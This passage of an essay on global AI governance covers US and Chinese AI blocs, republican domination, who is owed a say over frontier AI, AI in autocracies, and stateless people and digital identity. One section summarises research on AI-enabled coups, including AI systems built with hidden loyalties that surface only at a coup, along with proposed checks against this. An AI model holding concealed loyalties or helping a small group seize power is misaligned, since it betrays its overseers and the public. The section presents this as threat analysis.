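Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people, joined both groups. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later to Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. This alarmed American officials. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter telling the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June that they could not take part in both camps. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", officials wrote. In October the department said publicly that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively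 engaging in initiatives with a competing vision for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, called her country's position "very precarious" in an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

### Power without control

Pettit defines domination as uncontrolled power over another, whether or not anyone uses it. By that test, the unpublished cryptographic weaknesses are the clearest case, even if the American government never reads anyone's messages. A government that knows of a flaw in another country's encryption may be able to read its messages, and the other country can't stop it until it replaces its systems. However, knowing about a weakness is not the same as having a working attack.

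Refusing to sell chips is harder to classify, because a state that declines to sell something has not obviously interfered with anyone. Few would say that a country dominates others by refusing to sell them its fighter jets. But if a country depends on the supply, for instance because its hospitals and tax offices run on American chips and models, a threat to cut it off has the same effect as a threat to take away something the country already has.

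The State Department's line goes further, because it penalises a different choice. Joining WAICO looks like a sovereign liberty, since every people could join without harming the others. Yet a Pax Silica member that joins now stands to lose investment and access to technology. The department could reply that any group may choose its members, and that a country in both groups might pass sensitive technology to China. That risk is a fair reason for banning such transfers, but a much weaker one for banning membership in WAICO. A government that leaves WAICO only to keep its chip supply has probably failed the straight-talk test.

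The pace of development fits the test poorly. An American company that trains a better model does not interfere in any particular choice of the Peruvian government. If the model endangers Peruvians, the second condition fails, and if it gives the United States overwhelming superiority over Peru, domination may follow later. Until then, Peru can be completely free in Pettit's sense and still have no influence over the most consequential decision of the four.

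### Whether rivalry gives other countries power

One reply is that two rival suppliers are far less dangerous than one. Suppose a country gains 10 from belonging to the American bloc, 8 from the Chinese bloc and 15 from both. If the United States forces it to choose, it picks the American bloc and loses 5. But because the country could switch to the Chinese bloc, the United States can demand concessions worth at most 2. Without a Chinese bloc, it could demand up to 10.

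Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues in the Associated Press story that Beijing needs to court other countries because it is building a coalition, while Washington already has a strong network of allies. This, he says, gives power to "swing countries". IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training, new centres for applying AI and a weather system for 30 countries. Saudi Arabia has both a deal for advanced Nvidia chips and a platform built on a Chinese model. Indonesia, which has large deposits of nickel and copper, has joined WAICO, and an Indonesian economic official said that it should be able to belong to both groups. Singapore, where Anthropic is opening an office, is considering joining WAICO too.

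Kazakhstan, which belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, seems to be the best example. It has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion, and Chinese direct investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. But that Chinese investment came before WAICO existed and before Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica. Kazakhstan's critical minerals and cheap electricity would attract American and Chinese investors even if there were no blocs. It is also unclear what Kazakhstan has lost by belonging to both. It did not sign the San Francisco declaration, but neither did most other members.

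Bargaining power is also unevenly spread. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticised American policy for concentrating on a few wealthy dictatorships, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while mostly overlooking countries like Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. A country with no minerals, limited money and a small market has little to bargain with, although both sides may want its vote in international organisations.

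Less powerful countries could bargain together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that middle powers can keep a meaningful choice of technology if they work together. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) similarly recommends partnerships in which each member contributes its strengths. However, Chatham House has observed that middle powers do not seek alliances to gain collective leverage over the United States and China.

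Even a swing country that bargains successfully mostly gets better terms of access, which may include cheaper chips, a data centre or a model in its own language. It has no comparable way to obtain slower or safer frontier development, because both sides are generous to Kazakhstan out of a rivalry that also makes them unwilling to slow down. In the example, the country can refuse a concession worth more than 2 to the United States, but it cannot get either bloc to offer something that both have decided against.

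### How few people choose, and what others want

Donald Trump won the 2024 American presidential election with 77.3 million votes, according to the Federal Election Commission's official count. Those voters made up about 0.9 per cent of the world's population, which the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put at about 8.2 billion that year. Voters for all candidates together made up about 1.9 per cent. China's leaders do not face a competitive national election.

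These percentages are weak evidence on their own, because every national electorate is a small part of humanity and nobody objects that only Icelanders choose Iceland's government. The share matters only to the extent that the government's decisions affect everyone else, as American decisions about frontier AI do and most Icelandic decisions do not. Even then, people abroad might be content with what American voters and their president choose.

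Surveys suggest that many people do not trust the leading AI states to regulate AI effectively. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to do so. A median of 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union and 55 per cent for their own country. A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Seventy per cent thought regulation was necessary, but only 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. About three quarters expected international law to play a part.

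These answers are hard to reconcile with a policy of removing obstacles in order to win. But the surveys asked about trust and regulation in general, not about whether people would accept slower medical progress in exchange for more testing, and opinions may have changed since 2025. Opinion also varies among foreign countries, and Americans were among the most worried in Pew's results, with 50 per cent more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. A worldwide vote on the pace of AI might well show more disagreement within countries than between the United States and the rest.

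### Who is owed a say

Under the affected-interests principle, people are entitled to a vote on a policy because it affects their interests, not merely because they want a different one. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Robert Goodin (2007) argued that this principle leads much further than most of its supporters had noticed. They usually meant that a decision's electorate should consist of the people it actually affects. But whom it affects depends on what is decided, so nobody can draw up the list of voters beforehand.

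Suppose a parliament is deciding whether a company may release a model that would put foreign translators out of work. On this view, the translators should have had a vote if the parliament says yes, because they lose their jobs, but had no claim to one if it says no, because their lives go on as before. Goodin concludes that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision *might* affect. Since almost anything could go on the agenda, nearly everyone in the world would have a vote on nearly everything. An alternative is to limit each electorate to decisions that do not affect outsiders, which amounts to enforcing the second of the five conditions.

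Many philosophers reject the principle because its result is so sweeping. Robert Nozick had already offered a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer deeply affects all of them, but that does not give them a vote on whom she marries. A large stake in a decision may entitle people to consideration, or to compensation for a wrong, without entitling them to take part in it. Defenders of the subjection principle add that votes serve to justify the authority of laws to those who must obey them. Ludvig Beckman's *The Boundaries of Democracy* (2023), for instance, ties inclusion to being subject to a state's legal authority. The American regulator has no such authority over the foreign translators.

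The marriage example works because the woman has a right to decide alone. Whether a state has such a right over frontier AI is the point in dispute, so the example cannot settle it. The subjection principle also protects the leading AI states less than it seems to. In *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016), Goodin argued that states claim legal authority over many people outside their borders. Under export controls, for example, an engineer whose employer in Asia needs an American licence to sell its own chips is subject to an American rule. The principle may therefore entitle foreigners to a say in the chip rules, which bind some of them, but not in how fast companies build frontier models, which matters to far more people.

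### Whether states can still leave one another alone

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, thinks that before using either principle to decide who should vote on a common rule, one has to ask whether people must have a common rule at all. Kant held that people who cannot avoid interacting have a duty to live under shared laws. Lefkowitz argues, conversely, that people may choose whether to accept common rules if they can treat one another justly by limiting their interactions so that nobody sets back anyone else's fundamental interests.

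Lefkowitz thinks states are mostly in this position. They have a duty to obey a few basic rules, such as those against aggressive war and those that assign responsibility for cross-border pollution. If all states obeyed these rules, nobody's fundamental interests would suffer from what people in other states do. Further agreements, for example on trade, would be optional, and a state with little to gain could stay out. Lefkowitz adds that being permanently outvoted, which is already bad, is worse when there was no need to join the vote.

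Much AI policy fits this picture. For example, one country can allow AI tutors while another bans them. Chip sales also fit, as long as countries can manage without the chips. But if access to frontier AI became as necessary as access to medicines, refusing to sell might harm people's fundamental interests, and countries could no longer protect themselves by staying out of the market.

The risks of frontier development fit Lefkowitz's premise much less well. The premise would still hold if the leading AI states avoided endangering others by restraint at home, which they could in theory do. But they would first have to know how much risk is too much, and informed people disagree about this in good faith. If the American government accepts a 1 per cent chance of a worldwide catastrophe and Brazil's does not, the two countries cannot each have the level of risk they prefer. Limiting their dealings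 with each other would not help, because Brazilians would face the same risk even if the two countries traded no chips.

Lefkowitz suggests that climate policy may be among the very few matters in which all people have a significant and roughly equal stake. Laura Valentini had argued that Bangladeshis have a greater stake in it than Britons, because they will suffer more, and that votes should be proportional to stakes. Lefkowitz replies that Bangladeshis may want a lower peak temperature without having a greater stake in what the peak should be. The same reasoning applies to AI. A Californian who owns shares in an AI company may want to accept more risk than a Kenyan farmer does, but both would lose everything in the worst case, so they have a roughly equal claim to help decide how much risk to run.

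AI therefore changes the premise only for some decisions, and only if the danger of worldwide catastrophe is more than negligible. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can go on treating AI like trade. For those who take it seriously, the danger is an argument for common rules about the most dangerous models, but not for a world parliament that decides domestic questions such as whether Kazakhstan's courts may use chatbots.

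### Influence for the people affected

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists in Stockholm, start closer to the affected-interests principle. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they argue that everyone is affected by AI, so its development and use should arguably be under democratic control. Who should have a say, and how, depends on why we value democracy, which helps explain why the two principles are hard to reconcile. Including everyone affected is natural if we value democracy for protecting people's interests, but including everyone bound by the law may be enough if we value it for making legal authority acceptable to those under it.

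Their more recent chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), warns that control by powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies, and calls for structures that let the people affected influence how AI is regulated. This demand is more modest than Goodin's worldwide vote, and institutions could meet it much sooner. Foreign governments could, for example, have seats on a body that sets safety tests, or a right to object before a company publishes dangerous weights. But influence can also be almost worthless, as it would be if Washington invited comments from 190 governments and ignored them all. In Pettit's terms, the people affected would still need some assurance that their influence pushes decisions in a direction they can accept.

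Companies cannot supply this assurance by being open about their work. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept that technology companies may strengthen accountability and transparency, but argue that they lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic. Anthropic let foreign cryptographers check its results by publishing its lattice papers, but those cryptographers have no part in deciding what its next model will be used to look for or whom the company will tell about what it finds.

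## People ruled by governments they cannot hold to account

The fourth of the five conditions is that each people controls its own government. The number of people living where this condition fails depends on how one measures popular control and classifies a few very large countries.

### How many people live under autocracies

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects assessments of political institutions from thousands of scholars and other experts. Using these data, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The autocracies include four of the five most populous countries, so 74 per cent of the world's population, or about 6 billion people, live in them. V-Dem distinguishes four types of regime:

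| Type | What defines it | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little fairness or freedom of speech and association | 46% | India, Pakistan, Russia |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedoms | 19% | United States, Brazil, Britain |
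| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 7% | Germany, Japan, Chile |

India accounts for a large part of the 74 per cent of humanity living in autocracies. Its 1.44 billion people are about 18 per cent of humanity, so counting it as a democracy would lower the share to 56 per cent. Nord and colleagues mark the classification of Indonesia and Mexico as uncertain because both are so close to the dividing line, and counting them as democracies too would lower the share to about 52 per cent. But Nigeria and Kenya are only just on the democratic side. If they are counted as autocracies, along with India, Indonesia and Mexico, the share is about 78 per cent.

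The Lexical Index still classifies India as a democracy, according to Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026). V-Dem does not, and this difference also affects the recent trend. By V-Dem's classification, the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for most of that fall. Still, all the main indices show some democratic decline in India.

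Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores countries out of 100, using 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties. By this measure, 40 per cent of people live in Not Free countries, 39 per cent in Partly Free ones and 21 per cent in Free ones. India's rating as Partly Free, with 62 points, explains about half of the gap between Freedom House's 40 per cent and V-Dem's 74. The two organisations also measure different things. Freedom House rates the freedoms that individuals have in practice, which armed groups as well as governments can take away. This is not quite the same as control over the state.

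India is a mixed case for the fourth condition. In the 2024 general election, its voters took away the governing party's majority in parliament, which they could not have done in a sham election. But V-Dem's experts judge that the election authority has become less independent and that journalists and civil society have much less freedom. Voters who never learn that the police are using AI to identify protesters cannot punish anyone for it. Indians clearly influence their government, but it is less clear how far they direct it.

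China, which has about 17 per cent of the world's population, clearly belongs in this group, with a Freedom House score of 9 out of 100. It matters more than its share of the population suggests because it is one of the two leading AI states. The other is the United States. V-Dem's experts still consider its elections sound, but it lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, when its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third to its lowest level in over a century. The administration has made much of its AI policy by executive order, and when Congress doesn't check the president, voters have little control over such orders between elections.

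### A good policy that depends on the ruler

Suppose two countries forbid the police to use face recognition on crowds. In one, parliament passed the ban after a long public campaign, courts enforce it, and a government that repealed it would probably lose the next election. In the other, the ban exists because the ruler dislikes surveillance. On an ordinary day, people in the two capitals would see no difference. But if large protests break out, the ruler can have the police using face recognition within hours, and the subjects cannot stop it.

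The ruler in this example is Pettit's benevolent despot. The subjects had no influence on the ban, did not set the direction of policy and cannot change it. The government now does what they want, but it would do the same if they hated the ban and wanted cameras to catch thieves.

Good results are insecure if they depend on one person, which matters even to someone who cares only about results and might prefer a competent despot to a clumsy parliament. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the ruler has a change of heart or that a worse ruler takes over, the chance that a good policy lasts 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Democracies abandon good policies too, but their voters can bring them back, whereas a despot's subjects can only wait for the ruler to change course or be replaced. Pettit's objection doesn't depend on these odds, because in his view the despot dominates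 the subjects whether or not the policy lasts.

### Who could have changed China's rules for chatbots

China's interim measures on generative AI show who can influence policy in a closed autocracy. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft for comment. The draft required everything a system generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, and it covered research as well as public services. Chinese academics and companies objected. Seven agencies issued the final version in July. It exempted systems not offered to the public and asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, describes a process in which scholars, companies and competing ministries have some influence.

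The draft's requirement to uphold "core socialist values" stayed in the final version. Someone who wanted a chatbot that would discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 could also have sent in a comment. But newspapers could not have campaigned for the change, no court would have struck the rule down, and no opposition party could have promised to repeal it. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. China's legislature has the legal power to overrule the agency, but its members do not face competitive elections. In practice, only Xi and a small circle of senior officials could have removed the rule.

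Companies also lobby in democracies, and an ordinary European had very little effect on the EU's AI Act. But Europeans who dislike the Act can still publish their reasons, vote for parties that promise to change it, and challenge decisions under it in court. Chinese developers influenced the parts of their country's rules that slowed their business, but neither they nor their customers could challenge the parts that protect the Party.

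### Accountability without elections

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that a people could have a political voice without democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal democracies should accept "decent" peoples as equal members of international society. A decent people does not attack others, respects basic human rights, and has a legal system that its judges and officials sincerely believe serves the common good. It also has a *consultation hierarchy*, in which people belong to groups whose representatives the government must hear. Anyone may dissent, and officials must give dissenters a serious answer.

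Under such a government, officials drafting an AI law would have to consult the representatives of doctors, teachers and religious communities, and explain why they had rejected their objections. This gives people much more say than the despot's subjects have. Rawls put *benevolent absolutisms* in a separate category because they respect human rights but give their members no meaningful role in political decisions. Pettit allows for something similar to a decent people. According to *The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016), he accepts that an effective, non-oppressive state without democratic procedures may represent its people in an *indicative* sense, meaning that its actions are a fair indication of what they would want, although they have no democratic means to make it respond.

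Rawls was asking whom liberal peoples should tolerate, and a state can meet that test without being under its people's control. Members of a decent people have some influence over AI policy, and their government's duty to answer them makes that influence harder to ignore. But they cannot remove a government that hears their objections and then does what it had already planned. Rawls illustrated the idea of a decent people with an imaginary country, Kazanistan, and did not claim that any existing state met the standard.

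Much of the evidence on whether autocracies respond to their citizens comes from China, where local officials do respond to ordinary people, and respond more when ignoring them could cause trouble. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent online requests for help with welfare payments to the governments of 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third responded. When the request mentioned that people might take collective action, or that the writer might complain to higher officials, the response rate rose by roughly eight to ten percentage points. Describing the writer as a loyal Party member made no clear difference.

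Larger policies can also change under pressure. In late November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against severe Covid restrictions, and in December the government dropped most of them. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the virus was already escaping control and the restrictions were damaging the economy. But people who argue that autocracies can be responsive have a point when they say that a government that fears unrest has to pay attention to what people want.

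Censorship limits this influence. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) examines posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services. Censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of officials but deleted posts that could bring people together to act, even when those posts supported the government. Under such censorship, a citizen could complain online that a welfare office's software had rejected them unfairly, but would have much more trouble organising the other people it had rejected. The threat of collective action is part of what makes officials respond to complaints, so censoring calls to organise weakens the pressure on them.

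Officials may also respond to some groups less than others. *Ingroup Bias in Official Behavior* (Distelhorst and Hou, 2014) reports an experiment in which local officials in China were 33 per cent less likely to help people with Muslim names than people whose names suggested no minority background. Elected politicians elsewhere show ethnic bias too, so autocracy does not cause all such unfairness. But a person who fails to get help because of ethnic bias cannot regard it as bad luck, as Pettit's tough-luck test requires, and in China cannot vote to change it.

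On the whole, these findings show that people can make a government fix a problem, and sometimes abandon a policy, but cannot choose the government's aims or replace the people who set them. This limited influence still matters, because a government that fears angry crowds will probably be more careful than one that doesn't about using an AI system that denies people their pensions.

### Whether outsiders may decide instead

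If a government does not speak for its people, other states might seem free to overrule it. For example, a coalition of democracies could supply a dictatorship with AI services on condition that the coalition can shut them off, and do so whenever the dictator's police start tracking dissidents. Pettit's theory gives this idea some support, because it holds that only states that represent their peoples have a claim of their own against outside domination. Pettit has written that treating an oppressive state's independence as an ideal would be "madness", since it could protect mass murder.

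Gädeke argues that dominating even an unrepresentative state dominates its people. They may not control their government now, but they share institutions that they cannot simply leave, and they keep the power to bring those institutions under their control one day. Gädeke calls this their *constitutive power* and illustrates it with a small dictatorship dominated by a much stronger neighbour. Rebels overthrow the dictator and try to build a free state, but they can do so only in ways that the neighbour permits, so the neighbour had power over the people's future even while the dictator ruled.

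The coalition's switch would have the same effect. If the dissidents won, their new government would inherit hospitals and tax offices that foreigners could turn off. The coalition's good intentions would not help. Pettit suggested that dominating an oppressive state might be justified if it reduced the domination its people suffer at home. Gädeke objects that somebody has to judge whether it would, and that if the powerful state judges this for itself, it is already acting as a master. Domination is also a lasting relationship, so its effects are hard to predict and it does not end when the original reason for it disappears. Outside pressure can also strengthen the local elites it is meant to weaken.

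Gädeke argues that outsiders can legitimately interfere under common institutions in which the affected people have standing, but that a benefactor's power to interfere whenever it likes cannot be legitimate. In practice this is close to Pettit's view that states should help oppressed peoples only together with other states and under widely recognised standards. A joint decision to stop selling surveillance systems to a police force that is shooting protesters could satisfy both of them, but a switch held permanently by one foreign government would not.

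The argument is convincing about the switch but less so as a reason for patience, because it relies on people keeping the power to remake their state. Leaving the state alone no longer protects that power if AI lets a ruler eliminate it.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can work slowly or leak documents, and taxpayers can hide their income. The greatest threat to a dictator usually comes from insiders. Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that coups removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed about one in ten. Ordinary people in autocracies therefore have little direct power over their rulers, but those rulers need the cooperation of many insiders, who have relatives and neighbours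 among the ruled.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens without anyone planning it. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing the companies that run them, and it loses little when citizens strike, emigrate or refuse to enlist. People might keep the right to vote but lose the other kinds of pressure that make votes effective. The same companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, weakening citizens further.

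States with large oil revenues are a partial comparison, since they too can fund themselves without taxing most of their people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. If AI revenue works the same way, it may not destroy established democracies. Oil states still need human police officers, however, so their history cannot show what would happen if a government no longer needed those either.

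Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of failure is unlikely if developers can cheaply make AI systems do what their users intend. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them and defend their interests. That hope is reasonable for someone who can choose among many systems, but much less so in a country where the government licenses every chatbot and the only one on sale will not discuss how to organise a protest. Greenblatt worried more about small groups using AI to take power, and such a country has no independent institutions to prevent that.

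*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them loyalties that stay hidden until the coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and attack better than anyone who might resist them.

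The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse and raise the alarm. If it needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If it needs only ten people because AI does the rest of the work, the chance is about 90 per cent. Real conspirators choose accomplices they trust, and one refusal may not be enough to stop them, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

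Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control an army's AI. Their coup scenarios are open to doubt, since armies are slow to give up human command, and rival ministries and foreign governments will have AI too. The recommendations also have a weakness in countries that are already autocracies, because an AI system that follows the law protects people only if the law limits the ruler. Where the law gives the ruler nearly unlimited power, a robot soldier that always obeyed it would serve the ruler more reliably than a human soldier, who might hesitate.

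The best evidence so far that AI weakens pressure on rulers concerns surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of unrest in China with records of local government purchases. After unrest, local governments bought more face-recognition technology, and where they had bought more, later unrest was lower than expected under otherwise comparable conditions. The companies that won these contracts then developed more new products for both government and commercial customers, so China's demand for control helped advance its AI industry.

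Surveillance can make rulers less generous too. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced a digital surveillance system. After introducing it, the counties arrested more political activists and spent more on public security, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that rulers who cannot tell opponents from supporters have to keep everyone reasonably content, but surveillance lets them identify opponents and arrest them instead. If that is right, surveillance weakens an unelected government's reasons to respond to its people.

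Surveillance has not ended protest in China, though. Freedom House recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent there in the third quarter of 2025, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. These figures are compatible with both studies, because there might have been even more protest without the cameras. They also suggest that many Chinese people still think protesting is worth the risk. AI can also help protesters, for example by drafting a petition or finding irregularities in a local budget, but the government decides which AI services they may use.

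### Whether to count these governments

Anyone who adds up national controls has to decide whether a government like China's counts as exercising control for its people. Counting it would suggest that 1.4 billion people have a say that they do not have. On V-Dem's figures, counting all autocracies would do the same for about 6 billion people who cannot properly hold their governments to account. But if these governments are left out, nobody represents their peoples when states negotiate about AI. A council of the countries that V-Dem classes as democracies would represent only 26 per cent of humanity, or 44 per cent with India, and would make decisions for everyone else. It would also lack China, one of the two leading AI states.

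Distinguishing what a government can enforce from whom it can speak for resolves part of the difficulty. Xi Jinping's government can stop a training run in Inner Mongolia, and no council of democracies can. Any worldwide limit on frontier models therefore needs its agreement, and would make people safer in China as well as elsewhere. That agreement would add to what human beings can do about AI, but it would not be evidence that the Chinese people had agreed. Their silence is not evidence that they object, either.

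Pettit gives another reason for including unrepresentative governments in discussions. Nearly all of them claim to speak for their peoples, and a government that makes this claim in public loses standing with other states when it openly ignores its people's interests. Gädeke wants every state to be a full member of the international order, but would also let peoples take part without going through their governments. International bodies could include small panels of citizens chosen to reflect the wider population, and groups and individuals could challenge the bodies' decisions.

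A panel on AI might hear from a Chinese nurse or an Iranian student whose government would never have sent them. But both would have to go home afterwards, and an intelligence service could use AI to search everything they had said. Exiles can speak more freely, but nobody at home chose them, and they may want different things from those who stayed. Such panels could give people under autocracies some influence on international decisions about AI, but no control over the AI their own governments use on them.

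## Stateless people and others with no government to speak for them

Even a government that ignores its people usually claims to speak for them. The fifth condition, that everyone belongs to a people, fails for anyone whom no state claims. Refugees, migrant workers, the Taiwanese and Indigenous peoples also fit badly into a world of states, but for different reasons, so giving them a say over AI would require different changes.

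### Stateless people

A stateless person is someone whom no state considers a national under its law. The UN refugee agency's yearly report, *Global Trends* (2026), counted 4.5 million at the end of 2025, including people whose nationality is undetermined. The true number is probably much higher, because the figure covers only 100 countries. According to the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Global Overview*, about half of all countries report nothing, including many with large stateless populations, and some report only part of theirs.

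Nobody has a reliable larger figure. In 2014 the Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion, a think tank, estimated that more than 15 million people were stateless, or one person in 500, as Batha (2014) reported in *Why we need to end statelessness*. UNHCR then estimated 10 million, but it has since dropped that figure for lack of data, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2024). The alliance's *Solutions to Ending Childhood Statelessness* (2026) cites a World Bank figure of 850 million, but this counts people who lack proof of legal identity, many of whom have a nationality and cannot prove it.

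Most stateless people live in the country where they were born (Manby, 2025, *Statelessness and Digital Identity*). Their situation exposes a gap in Pettit's definition of a people as those whom a state rules and claims to speak for. A state usually claims to speak for those it rules, but it can police stateless residents and run AI systems on them while insisting that they are foreigners.

Statelessness will not end soon. UNHCR recorded 46,100 stateless people who acquired a nationality or had it confirmed in 2025. At that rate, it would take 98 years for even the reported 4.5 million to do so, and children are still being born stateless. In 24 countries, mothers cannot pass on their nationality on the same terms as fathers.

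### The Rohingya and digital identity

The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, are the largest known stateless group. UNHCR counts 1.8 million of them, 41 per cent of all reported stateless people, and 1.2 million live as refugees in Bangladesh. Myanmar's authorities have repeatedly confiscated and cancelled their identity documents since the 1970s, and a 1982 law requires people to prove that their ancestors lived in the country before 1823, according to Context's *Myanmar’s Rohingya see gradual erosion of citizenship*.

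Myanmar is building a national digital identity system despite a civil war, according to Liang (2026) in *Myanmar’s digital ID strategy comes amid a fraught landscape*. Its smart card stores fingerprints and facial data, and people need it to register a SIM card, use a bank or claim benefits. *Myanmar*, a country profile by Nationality For All, a group that works on statelessness, finds no credible evidence that Rohingya with temporary papers can get the card. The Danish Immigration Service (2025) reports that only a few Rohingya have obtained citizenship or identity cards, often through bribes. A person without a phone number or a bank account can hardly use AI services, let alone influence the rules for them.

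But registration can be dangerous. From 2018, UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh jointly collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from Rohingya refugees, who needed the resulting cards to get food and health care. Bangladesh then sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports interviews with 24 refugees, 23 of whom said they had believed the exercise was only a count and a way to get the card. One man was not asked whether his data could be shared with Myanmar, but later noticed that someone had ticked "yes" on his receipt, which was printed only in English.

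UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said its staff had explained the purposes and obtained consent. The sample was only 24 refugees, and 21 of them were on lists of people Myanmar had cleared for return, so they may not be typical. However, UNHCR officials had said publicly in 2018 that the exercise was not linked to repatriation, which supports the refugees' account.

By the end of July 2026, Myanmar had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 names on Bangladesh's list, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). It accepted 308,797 people as former residents of Rakhine, said it could not verify 113,507, and accused the other 4,241 of involvement in terrorism. Former residence does not confer citizenship, and Myanmar still does not recognise the Rohingya as one of its ethnic groups, so its officials could use the refugees' data to judge them without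 having any obligations to them as members of a people.

Manby argues that inclusion in an identity register is the wrong measure of success, because it does nothing for people whose nationality is in doubt and may make their position worse. Bangladesh will soon be a test of this, as its government aims to introduce a single digital identity in about two years, within a wider AI-enabled system for public and financial services (Chandrasekera 2026, *Bangladesh plans single digital ID as gateway to public services*). Nationality For All's *Digital ID Overview* notes that Bangladesh often denies registration to Rohingya refugees. Refugees left out of the new system may lose access to services, while any enrolled as foreigners would be easier for officials to track and would still have no vote on how the system works.

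Manby's remedies concern nationality more than technology. Manby recommends that officials help people without papers establish their nationality, accept other kinds of evidence, and let them appeal to a court. Where the law offers no route to citizenship, legislators have to create one. A rule requiring accurate and unbiased AI would help a Rohingya woman wrongly matched to someone else by face recognition, but it would not give her a government that answers to her.

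### Refugees

Most refugees have a nationality, but their state persecutes them or cannot protect them. UNHCR counted 41.6 million refugees at the end of 2025, including 6 million Palestinians under a separate UN agency and 7.2 million others who need international protection. Of the 35.6 million under UNHCR's mandate, 70 per cent are in situations that have lasted at least five years.

Governments already use AI on people who have no government to speak for them. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software to analyse applicants' dialects as a clue to where they come from. If the software misjudges a Syrian who fled the Syrian government, that applicant cannot turn to that government for help and has no vote in Germany. The applicant may be able to appeal to a German court, which could correct the error but would not give the applicant a say in whether the office uses such software.

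Pettit treats refugees as people whom other states have a remedial duty to provide for. But Pettit also counts long-term residents as citizens, so refugees who have settled in a country should eventually share in control of its government. In 2025, however, countries reported naturalising or granting permanent residence to only 93,500 refugees, about one in 380 of those under UNHCR's mandate.

### Residents without citizenship

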